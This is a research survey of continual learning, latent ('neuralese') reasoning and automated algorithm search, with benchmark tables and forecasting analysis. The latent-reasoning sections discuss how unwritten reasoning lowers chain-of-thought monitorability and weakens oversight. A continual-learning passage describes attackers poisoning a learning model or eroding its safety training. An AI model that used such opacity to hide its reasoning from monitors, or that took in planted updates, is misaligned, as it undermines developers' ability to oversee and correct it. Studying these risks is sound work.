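B is the number of background batches of ordinary web text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is zero, so the slot doesn't change, however active it is now. If only nine use it, the logarithm is 4.6. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores.

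In the main test, a model with 1.3 billion weights had to learn 1,000 trivia facts one after another from paraphrases. The sparse method changed 500 slots in each update and learned the facts as well as ordinary training of all weights and LoRA did. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% after ordinary training, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with the sparse method. A second test, in which the model learned from Wikipedia passages, gave a similar pattern.

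The comparison used a different optimiser for the sparse method than for the others, since each method worked best with its own. The sparse method still forgot less when all of them used the same optimiser. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) then added memory layers to pretrained models, which learned quickly and forgot little. Ordinary training taught the models little and severely lowered their scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

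These are the clearest numbers in the field, but they concern facts, each of which can plausibly be stored in a few slots. Skills such as managing a difficult client or debugging an unfamiliar system probably depend on weights throughout a network, and neither study tested whether sparse updates can teach such skills.

### A memory that changes while it reads

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, put a small network inside a language model and let its weights change as the model reads. For each token, the model produces a key and a value, as in attention. The small network, called the memory, tries to return the value when given the key. Its error drives the update:

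Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M stands for the memory's weights, and ℓ is the squared difference between the value the memory returns and the correct value. The gradient ∇ℓ, which the Google team calls surprise, is large when the memory is badly wrong. θ sets how strongly the new surprise counts, η how much of the previous change carries over, and α how much of the old memory fades. The model computes all three from the current token. It learns when to store and when to forget during ordinary training, and it continues to apply those rules after deployment.

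Suppose the memory is a single weight, currently 0, the key is 1 and the value is 5, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0. The gradient is −10, so the weight moves to 1. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is only −8, because the memory is less wrong. The new surprise adds 0.8 and half of the previous change adds 0.5, which brings the weight to 2.3. The part carried over from the previous change helps the memory record what follows a surprising event, even if the later tokens are less surprising.

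To recall something, the model sends a query through the memory without changing it. Ordinary attention handles recent text. The memory has a fixed size, so reading a long document doesn't require a growing key-value cache.

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. Versions with attention averaged up to 52.5% on eight language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer of the same size and 51.4% for the best rival design. In the hardest form of a test that hides one piece of information in 16,000 tokens of text, one Titans version found it 95% of the time, while three recurrent designs never found it.

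In each of these tests, the model read a single text and answered questions about it, so the results show better memory for long inputs but not improvement over months of work.

An independent test was less encouraging. Google had not released its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design at a small scale in *Titans Revisited*. On a task of filling in missing words, the rebuilt model scored 5.51%, close to a standard model's 5.58%. It scored 5.23% without the memory, so the memory helped a little. They then froze the rest of the trained model and let only the memory learn from news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training made it slowly worse. They suspect that the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory.

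That result is a warning about adding a memory to a model that otherwise stays fixed, but weak evidence against Titans itself. The rebuilt models got only about one missing word in 18 right, so they had learned little to begin with, and limited hardware forced the team to cut texts into very short pieces.

### Weights that change at different speeds

In a deployed transformer, attention adapts to every new token, but the weights never change. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) adds a chain of blocks that update at rates between these two extremes. Each block adds up proposed changes to its weights over a fixed number of tokens, applies them all at once, and starts again.

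Suppose a model has three blocks that update every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens respectively. Over 100,000 tokens, the fastest block changes 100 times, the middle one ten times and the slowest once. New text may overwrite something in a fast block while a slower one still holds it. Training also links the blocks' starting weights, so the fast block can later recover the lost knowledge. The extra computation is moderate because the model changes only the blocks that are due for an update.

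The team's model, Hope, combines this chain with a more flexible Titans memory, which also adapts how it forms keys and values and how it decides the strength of its updates. A variant, Hope-Attention, uses ordinary attention with the chain. The team trained the models scored below from scratch, separately for each of the two tests.

| Model | Average on common-sense tests (1.3 billion weights) | Retrieving an entry among several in 16,000 tokens |
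|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.4% | 61.4% |
| Titans, without attention | 56.8% | 8.2% |
| Hope | 58.0% | 14.8% |
| Hope-Attention | not reported | 60.8% |

Hope is better than the transformer at general language tasks but, like other designs with a fixed-size memory, much worse at looking up exact details, so any practical system would probably keep attention as well. Hope's lead on the common-sense tests grew from 2.2 points at 760 million weights to 4.7 at 1.3 billion. This could be an early sign that the lead grows with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish that, and the larger models were also trained on more text per weight.

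For the tests closest to continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues took Meta's Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights, converted their fixed blocks into blocks that update at different speeds, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. On three datasets where the model had to sort texts into a growing number of categories, Hope beat an unconverted Llama that relied on its context window, a method with a separate learner, and elastic weight consolidation.

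In another test, the model learned Manchu and Kalamang, two languages that barely appeared in its training data, one after the other, and then translated both into English. The unconverted model lost most of the gains it had made when learning each language alone. With three extra levels of memory, Hope nearly matched its scores for learning one language at a time. But two languages are a short sequence, and the team says that forgetting is not "solved" in general. In their view, a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room for new information.

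### Learning in a sleep phase

If capacity is the limit, one answer is to add more of it as the model learns. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, published in June, build on Hope by giving the model periods in which it takes in no new data. Before a fast block changes, the model goes through three steps:

1. It calculates the change to the fast block but does not apply it yet.
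2. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block. It trains only these, so that the model with the changed fast block gives the same outputs as the model did before.
3. It applies the change, and clears any extra weights that earlier sleep phases had added to the fast block.

The new weights therefore keep what the change would otherwise have erased. The model generates the text for step 2 itself, so the method needs no archive of old training data. In a further phase called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. It trains separate copies of itself on different pieces of this material, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for writing the pieces that helped. Dreaming builds on an earlier method called SEAL.

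One experiment measured how well a model could answer questions about passages it had studied but could no longer see.

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the raw passages taught the model almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from training it on text it generated itself, which SEAL already did. The rest of the method added three points to SEAL's result for 200 passages.

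The other results are also modest. On the 2024 AIME maths exam, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model scored 79.2% with sleep and 76.6% with the best alternative, a difference of less than one question out of 30. On abstract puzzles, the success rate was 80% with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL, but there were only eight test puzzles. No experiment ran a model through the hundreds of sleep phases that a year of work might require. The added weights would also accumulate in the slowest block unless the model pruned them.

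### Networks that stop learning

Long use may cause a different failure. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, from the group of the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, found that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. After enough tasks, a deep network learns about as poorly as a shallow one. Many of its units go dormant or become near-copies of one another, which leaves fewer useful units to train. The effect may not appear over a small number of tasks, so a short test like the one with two languages could miss it.

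The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but also resets a very small share of its units at each step. It picks units that contribute little, judged by the size of their outputs and outgoing weights. It gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the reset doesn't disturb what the network currently does. The unit then can't be reset again for a grace period, which gives it time to learn something useful. With this change, the networks kept learning for as long as the group tested them.

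The experiments covered image recognition and reinforcement learning, with networks far smaller than a language model. They also tested the ability to learn, which is separate from keeping old knowledge. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published result is weaker than that claim. Resetting only idle units leaves the useful ones in place, but ordinary training can still overwrite them, as it did in the two-weight example.

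### How far the tests are from leading models

None of the five methods has a published test at frontier scale.

| Method | What changes after release | Largest model in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory updates | The most relevant slots of a memory layer | 1.3 billion weights |
| Titans | A small memory network, while reading | 760 million |
| Hope | Blocks of weights at several speeds | 1.3 billion from scratch, 8 billion converted |
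| Sleep | Newly added weights, between periods of use | 8 billion |
| Continual backpropagation | All weights, with resets of idle units | Far below language-model size |

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, 84 times as many as the largest models in the table. Training the largest Hope model that the team built from scratch took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual formula of 6 × weights × tokens. That is roughly 1/400 of the operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Google may have run larger experiments privately. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, has said the company could build Titans into future Gemini models.

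Small tests could understate or overstate how useful these memories would be in larger models. Their benefit might grow with scale, as the transformer's did, but forgetting might also get worse.

Training data may be another obstacle. Books and web pages rarely show someone failing at a job, receiving feedback and improving over several months, so even a model with a suitable memory might never learn to use it to improve at a job. *CLaaS* (2026) takes a step towards better data by training a deployed model on feedback about its own outputs, while rehearsing earlier experiences to limit forgetting. Developers could also use reinforcement learning on very long tasks, but each attempt would be expensive.

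### Why success could shorten timelines

New employees become much more useful over their first months as they learn how a company works, and little of that is written down. A model that could learn the same way might take over jobs it can't do now, even if it scored no better on exams. Models already know more facts than any person and can take in hundreds of pages at once, but they don't retain what they read after deployment. If that is all that keeps them out of most jobs, fixing it would quickly make them far more useful.

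Running many copies of a model could add to the effect. A thousand copies, each working eight hours, gather 8,000 hours of experience in a day, which is about four years of full-time work for one person. If every copy could use what the others had learned, the model would soon have more experience of a profession than any human.

Sharing is easy when one copy learns and the others take its weights. Combining changes from a thousand copies is much harder, because changes made separately can conflict, just as tasks A and B did. A developer could instead collect records from all the copies and train once on everything, which is close to what laboratories already do when they prepare a new version. *Continual Learning in Transition* treats the whole series of post-training rounds and model versions as a continual-learning problem. On this view, the breakthrough would shorten the interval between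 updates from months to days and let a model learn from private work that never reaches the developer. That would still be a large change, but a smaller one than going from a model that doesn't learn to one that does.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the lack of continual learning as his first reason for expecting human-level AI later than many people at the leading laboratories do, so a solution should bring forecasts like his forward. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), recorded in September, he asked three researchers which technical failure would best explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named poor generalisation to the real world together with unsolved continual learning, though he thought such a failure to generalise was unlikely. John Schulman,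 a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, agreed with Millidge's answer and added that models have weaker judgement than people and cannot check their own work well enough.

These answers suggest that continual learning may be one of several missing pieces. If judgement and self-checking are also bottlenecks, continual learning would help, but those bottlenecks would limit how much. Nobody knows how well continual learning would have to work. A model that remembered a week's lessons imperfectly might be good enough for some jobs and useless for others.

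### What speaks against it

Personal weights would make models more expensive to run. A chip normally loads a model's weights once per step and uses them for many users at once. If every user had different weights, the chip would have to load each set separately. A personal memory of 1 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes 2 gigabytes, and Titans needs another 2 gigabytes for the carried-over changes. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can keep a million tokens of ordinary context in 0.9 gigabytes.

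The cost of continual learning depends heavily on the method. In the main experiment by Lin and colleagues, one update changes 500 slots, which hold about 500,000 numbers and take up a megabyte. A company could also share one set of changes among all its employees. Cost alone therefore seems unlikely to rule out continual learning, but it favours designs that change few weights.

A less obvious problem is that developers replace their models every few months, and the weights one model has learned will not normally fit its successor. Written notes carry over without any work. To keep what the old model had learned in its weights, a company would need to store the underlying experience and train the new model on it.

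Safety is a harder problem. Developers test a model before release, but those tests apply only to the weights it had then. Later updates could erode its safety training, just as they could erode anything else it had learned. A user could deliberately teach the model something harmful, or an attacker could plant false information in documents it reads. If all copies of the model shared the resulting update, they would all have the same fault.

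People can also read a note and delete it, but they can't easily tell what a change to millions of weights has done. Restoring an earlier version would remove a fault, but also everything the model had learned since. A more selective repair may not work. When Han and colleagues edited the affected weights after training, they recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten. A developer could test every update before using it, but would lose some of the speed that made continual learning attractive.

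Researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting since 1989, and many methods have reduced it in small tests but have not become standard in deployed models. This is a strong reason to doubt that any one new method will succeed. It is weaker evidence that the problem is unsolvable, since deep networks also progressed slowly for decades before 2012.

The progress of 2026 is the best argument against treating continual learning as necessary. Models with fixed weights kept improving, both in mathematical research and in the length of the tasks they could complete. Continual learning may still be necessary for jobs in which skill builds up over months, but the newest models are mostly untested on such jobs.

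### What a sudden advance would look like

If a method worked, it could spread quickly because developers might not have to train new models from scratch. The team converted Llama into Hope using 15 billion tokens of text, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. A laboratory that found a similar conversion for its best model could release the converted model within weeks, and it would affect every workplace that already used the original.

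As with better notes, the usual charts would show little change at first, because they rely on self-contained tasks. The clearest difference would be that a model improved between releases. Today a model's scores are fixed until the developer replaces it, so capability rises in steps. With continual learning, each model would keep getting better at its own job, so the breakthrough would change the slope of progress on that kind of work for as long as the model kept learning.

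A convincing test would need a control. Researchers could give two copies of the same leading model the same job, notes and search tools for three months, while updating only one copy's weights. The result would be strong evidence of a breakthrough if that copy became clearly better at new tasks, kept its old scores on general tests, and was still improving after thousands of updates. Removing both copies' notes at the end would show how much the updated weights had stored.

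LongMemEval-V2's questions about recurring workplace problems offer an early sign that takes less effort to obtain. A coding agent got about half of them wrong even with the right records. If a model that had worked in those settings answered most of them without any records, it would have learned something the agent did not get from stored text. That result would cover only one small set of office tasks, so the three-month comparison would still be worth running.

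## Reasoning that is not written out

In latent reasoning, a model carries out intermediate steps in its internal numbers instead of writing them as text. These steps last only as long as one answer, whereas continual learning would store a model's experience permanently in its weights. Every transformer does some latent reasoning, because each layer passes a list of numbers to the next before the model picks a token. Several new architectures let this computation run for much longer. The newest language models are also much better at solving problems without visible steps, for reasons that may have little to do with architecture.

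### How much a token leaves out

A transformer's top layer produces a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, for the token it is processing. The model uses this vector to choose the next token, then starts again at the bottom layer with the chosen token. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the chosen token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many.

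*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* quotes this argument from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. They call reasoning in such vectors "neuralese" and suggest that feeding the vectors back into the model could transmit over 1,000 times more information than text.

The comparison overstates the bottleneck. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the key-value cache keeps intermediate results from every earlier token, and later tokens can read them without going through text. However, later tokens can use a result only in layers above the one that produced it. If the model reaches a result at layer 60 of 100, 40 layers remain for further work. The top layer's output never enters the cache. A calculation that needs more layers has to return to the bottom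 layer as text, which is one reason written steps help.

The vector also adds no information, since anyone with the same weights could recalculate it from the text so far. Feeding it back does save computation, which matters when the lower layers would otherwise have to repeat a calculation that took all 100 layers the first time.

Little direct evidence exists on how much of a vector a model can use. *Language Mixers IV*, a researcher's blog post, describes small models that regenerate 512 or more tokens, with some errors, from the vector of a single token. So a vector can hold far more than one token does. But the researcher trained those models specifically to compress text, and storing a passage is easier than reasoning with it.

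### Replacing written steps with vectors

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called Coconut, in which the model reasons without choosing tokens. At each reasoning step, it feeds the vector from its top layer back in as the next input, then writes the answer in ordinary text. The team first trained the model on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with vectors, one step at a time.

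A vector may have the advantage of representing several options at once. Suppose a puzzle states that every A is a B and every A is a C, and asks whether every A is a D. A written chain has to follow B or C first and go back if the choice was wrong. A vector can represent both, so the next step can explore both.

The team tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with school maths problems and with logic puzzles that have many such branches.

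| Method | Maths (GSM8K) | Branching puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |

Coconut did clearly worse than written steps at maths but clearly better at the puzzles, and it used about a third as many steps on both. The vectors may not explain the puzzle result, though. Another method in the same comparison, which trained the model to drop its written steps without replacing them, scored about 98% on the puzzles.

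Work on Coconut has mostly used small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced it on GPT-2 and two newer models, the larger of which has 4 billion weights.

### What feedback does to training

Coconut loses the transformer's main practical advantage, parallel training, because it feeds vectors from earlier tokens back in as input. The input at token 1,000 includes the vector from token 999, which depends on the vector from token 998, and so on. An exact calculation therefore takes 1,000 passes in sequence, as in the recurrent networks that the transformer replaced.

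Wang and colleagues found a cheaper approximation. Their model still writes every token but combines it with the previous vector before the next step:

uₜ = (W hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(G eₜ)

Here hₜ₋₁ is the top-layer vector from the previous step, eₜ is the list of numbers that represents the new token, and W and G are tables of weights. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each part of the vector reaches the bottom layer. The extra work is less than 1% of the computation for each token.

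Training goes over the same text more than once:

1. The model processes the whole text in the ordinary way and keeps the top-layer vector at every position.
2. It moves these vectors one position to the right, combines them with the tokens, and processes the whole text again in parallel.
3. In some batches it does this a third time, using the vectors from the second pass.

With *k* passes, a vector can influence inputs up to *k* − 1 tokens later. In one run, 75% of the batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. Without the three-pass batches, the model became unstable once it fed vectors back more often than in training. With them, it remained stable for 30 steps, and Wang and colleagues saw similar stability over 1,000 steps. They do not know exactly why three passes are enough.

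Their models had 1 billion weights and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They roughly matched ordinary transformers that had trained on 1.5 times as many tokens, or twice as many when the model also read its prompt in two or three passes. With the mixture above, the additional passes mean that training takes 0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28 times as much compute, so the gains measured in compute are only about 1.2 and 1.6 times. Even these figures may overstate the benefit. A run with 400 tokens per weight is far beyond the 20 that the Chinchilla study recommended, so more data helps an ordinary model only slightly, and a larger model could probably reach the same level with less extra compute.

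A channel with thousands of times the nominal capacity therefore produced less than a twofold gain. This is the best available test of the bandwidth argument, but the training method may limit the channel. Training uses at most three passes, so it rewards a vector only for helping with the next few tokens and does little to encourage long unwritten reasoning.

### Repeating the same layers

Another approach passes each token through more layers without changing the step between tokens. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight. Researchers call such designs looped transformers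 or recurrent-depth models.

Training stays parallel because at each repetition a token needs only the results of earlier tokens from the same repetition. Looping reduces the memory needed for weights, but each repetition takes as much computation as a separate block of the same size.

Geiping and colleagues report that more repetitions at answer time greatly improved performance on reasoning tasks, with no specially prepared training data, though they call the model a proof of concept. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that the model very rarely used 64 repetitions in training but could use that many effectively afterwards. A developer might therefore train a model with few repetitions and run it with many more, although it is unclear whether a very large number would be practical.

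Some of the benefit may come from depth alone. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) estimates that greater depth gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1.6 at 10²⁰ operations and projects a gain of 3.1 at 10²⁶. The gain would then grow by about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute. The estimate is not specific to latent reasoning, and the projection extends it by six orders of magnitude of compute.

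Looping and feedback differ greatly in how much unwritten reasoning they permit. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to compare them, based on the longest chain of calculations that does not pass through ordinary language. A normal written token restarts the count. The vectors in Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer do not. For a model with 100 layers that takes 1,000 steps, the simplest versions compare as follows:

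| Design | Layers in sequence without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 100 |
| Transformer that runs all its layers twice | 200 |
| Feedback of vectors at every step | 100,000 |

A looped model could move into the last row if a developer, to save memory, cached only the keys and values from the final repetition and let the first repetition of later tokens read them. Results could then travel from the top of the network back to the bottom at every step. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes this as one of many obvious routes to true recurrence.

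### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model re-examined

Some of the boldest claims for latent reasoning were made about a very small network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million weights. Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published it in June 2025. The company reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Social media posts about HRM drew more than 4 million views.

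HRM has two recurrent modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details, that take turns updating a shared internal state. After a short round of updates, it outputs a complete grid and a score used to decide whether to stop. If it continues, the grid goes through another round. Sapient modelled the two-speed hierarchy on the brain and presented it as the key to the result.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested this in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, down from 41%. That was a fairly large drop, but a model that had merely overfitted the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time.

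| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM, without tuning |
| One round of refining the grid instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | Score doubles |
| Training only on the 400 public puzzles used for scoring, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

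The hierarchy helped little, and even its small advantage may come from the additional compute HRM uses. Refinement helped much more, mainly during training. A model trained with many rounds of refinement scored over 15 points higher than one trained without it, even when both had to answer in a single pass. So HRM's success did not come mainly from long deliberation at answer time.

HRM had also trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it was later tested on, but not on the test answers. It identifies each puzzle by a code and can't attempt a puzzle whose code it didn't see in training. ARC Prize concludes that HRM in effect stores a small program for each puzzle in its weights. This is much narrower than a general ability to reason.

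The Tiny Recursive Model, a successor with only 7 million weights, later did better on the same puzzles, and ARC Prize reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that a substantial part of the ARC-AGI-1 score came from solving many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. Sapient's founder and colleagues have since applied the approach to text in HRM-Text (May 2026), which *Looped Transformers* (2026) cites.

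HRM's score was roughly right, but the explanation for it was mostly wrong. The explanation matters for forecasts because a new general architecture could be expected to help with many kinds of work, while a good way of fitting small networks to grid puzzles could not. ARC Prize needed about two months and a set of simple comparisons to tell the two apart.

### The largest looped model

The largest model of 2026 with a latent-reasoning design is probably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI has not published its size. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI used recurrent depth for part of Astra's architecture, as The Information first revealed. The known open models are far smaller, with up to 2.6 billion weights in ByteDance's Ouro and about 3 billion in Nanbeige4.2-3B. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes Ouro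 as the only open family that both reasons well and lets users vary the number of loops.

Astra's loops appear modest. According to IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应"AI推理不透明"争议* (2026), Pachocki said on 2 September that the number of sequential computing steps in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Vegesna and Dahal put leading models at about 100 layers. If GPT-4 was similar, Astra runs each token through at most about 200 layers in sequence. An ordinary 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs through 100,000. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that OpenAI also limits the technique to keep the written reasoning legible.

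Astra's test results do not establish how much looping helps. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On an independent index of coding agents, Astra was among the best but not far ahead of its competitors. These models differ in more than their architecture, so neither result isolates its effect.

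### Harder problems without visible steps

Most language models do not feed vectors back into themselves, but they can still reason within their layers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing out their working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). These times are estimates of difficulty, so the almost sevenfold increase is approximate.

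Better pretraining also improves reasoning without written steps, so Astra's improvement may come from both its pretraining and its loops. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that this ability improves as the pretrained model's perplexity falls. Some architectural changes improve it as well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by draganover, collects further evidence of a strong correlation with perplexity and adds that looping can increase the ability further.

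A better pretrained model can do more within the same number of layers. It may recognise a type of problem at once, or recall an intermediate result that a weaker model has to work out. This would also shorten its written reasoning. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a translation of Raschka's article, argues similarly that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than the related model Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody took this difference as evidence that Sol was hiding its reasoning.

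If unwritten reasoning follows pretraining loss, it should be more predictable than a new architecture, because developers can forecast loss from smaller runs. Yet its pace has still surprised specialists. Unwritten reasoning makes models harder to oversee, since developers rely partly on the written steps to check what an agent is doing. AISI's researchers warned in May 2026 that the conditions for overseeing AI would weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they track were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

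### What *AI 2027* assumed

*AI 2027* places "neuralese recurrence and memory" in March 2027. In the scenario, thousands of automated researchers at a fictional company help to develop a model that feeds its vectors back to its early layers and keeps a memory that is not text. Together with a better way to learn from long, expensive attempts at a task, this produces a coder better than any human. The company then makes algorithmic progress four times as fast as people could alone. The scenario doesn't estimate how much the architecture alone contributes.

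It discussed Coconut and suggested that leading companies had not adopted the idea because it prevents parallel training. It expected this to change as techniques improved and post-training took a larger share of compute. This expectation has some merit, because a model already writes its attempts one token at a time during reinforcement learning, so feeding vectors back adds little delay. But learning from those attempts would still require either a long sequential calculation or an approximation like the one Wang and colleagues use.

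Astra, a leading model with a form of recurrence, was released in early September 2026, about six months before the scenario's date. Its recurrence is much weaker than what the scenario describes. From what OpenAI has disclosed, the loops add a limited number of layers for each token, and there is no sign of a built-in memory. The evidence for true feedback comes from models with about 1 billion weights and suggests a gain below a factor of two. Memory designs that change their weights during use have no published tests above 8 billion weights.

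These results do not support the large jump in the scenario, but they do not rule it out, because the transformer's gain was also modest in small models and grew with compute. Researchers could test whether the factor of 1.5 is likely to grow by training full-bandwidth and ordinary transformers at several sizes and comparing how fast their losses fall. Many laboratories could afford to do this with models of 100 million to 10 billion weights.

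Memory may be the stronger reason to adopt such designs. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that almost any form of continual learning beyond text files would involve reasoning in vectors. Models can already do a great deal of sequential computation by writing out steps, so feedback has to compete with a method that works well. Notes are a weaker substitute for skills learned over months, so a built-in memory has more to add.

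## AI systems that search for better algorithms

Human researchers invented attention, chain-of-thought prompting and the training method behind reasoning models. AI systems now do part of this kind of research, from tuning small pieces of code to running whole experiments. If they speed up the work enough, the next breakthrough could arrive years earlier than it would at the past rate of discovery.

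### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines language models with an automatic test. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its steps:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is another program that scores solutions.
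2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs it has found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve compiles each new program and runs the evaluator on it.
5. It adds the correct programs with the highest scores to its collection and returns to step 2.

If the task is to speed up a calculation on a chip, the evaluator might reject any program that gives a wrong result and score the rest by running time. The language models can be wrong most of the time, because the evaluator discards their failures. The models' weights stay fixed, so progress accumulates in the collection of programs.

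A search that kept only the best program could get stuck, because the steps toward a better algorithm may include programs that are slower than the best one so far. AlphaEvolve therefore preserves some variety. It can let separate populations of programs develop side by side, or keep the best program of each length and complexity.

### Savings so far

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports these results:

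| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources |
| A multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cuts Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Code for FlashAttention | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |

These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they are small compared with past breakthroughs. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress runs at tenfold a year, and at that rate a 1% saving equals about a day and a half of progress. Strictly, the faster routine isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because it saves chip time without changing the number of operations.

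The gains from this kind of work are also limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that code already using 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. It also shows how the gains shrink when only one part of a process improves. Suppose training has two stages that each cost 50 units, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times cheaper cuts the total from 100 to 55. Making it 100 times cheaper cuts the total to 50.5, and no further improvement to that stage can bring the total below 50. Progress therefore speeds up only temporarily unless AI starts to improve the other stage too.

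Other groups reproduced the method within months. The open-source system *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

The larger finds of 2026 came from another field, quantum computing. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how teams of Gemini 4 agents improved well-known quantum algorithms, and a proof checker verified the solutions. According to figures quoted in らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), the agents cut the computation needed for a simulation of nuclear fusion by a factor of 11.8 and the memory from 5,650 to 4,338 error-corrected quantum bits. They also made arcsin, a routine that many other quantum algorithms use, 290 times faster.

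These algorithms show that automated search can find large improvements, at least where a computer can check a solution exactly, though they don't make language models cheaper to train. Finding a better network design is harder to automate this way because the evaluator has to train a network to test each design.

People still decide what counts as success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would steer it towards valid solutions. They often noticed a missing constraint only when they saw the first results.

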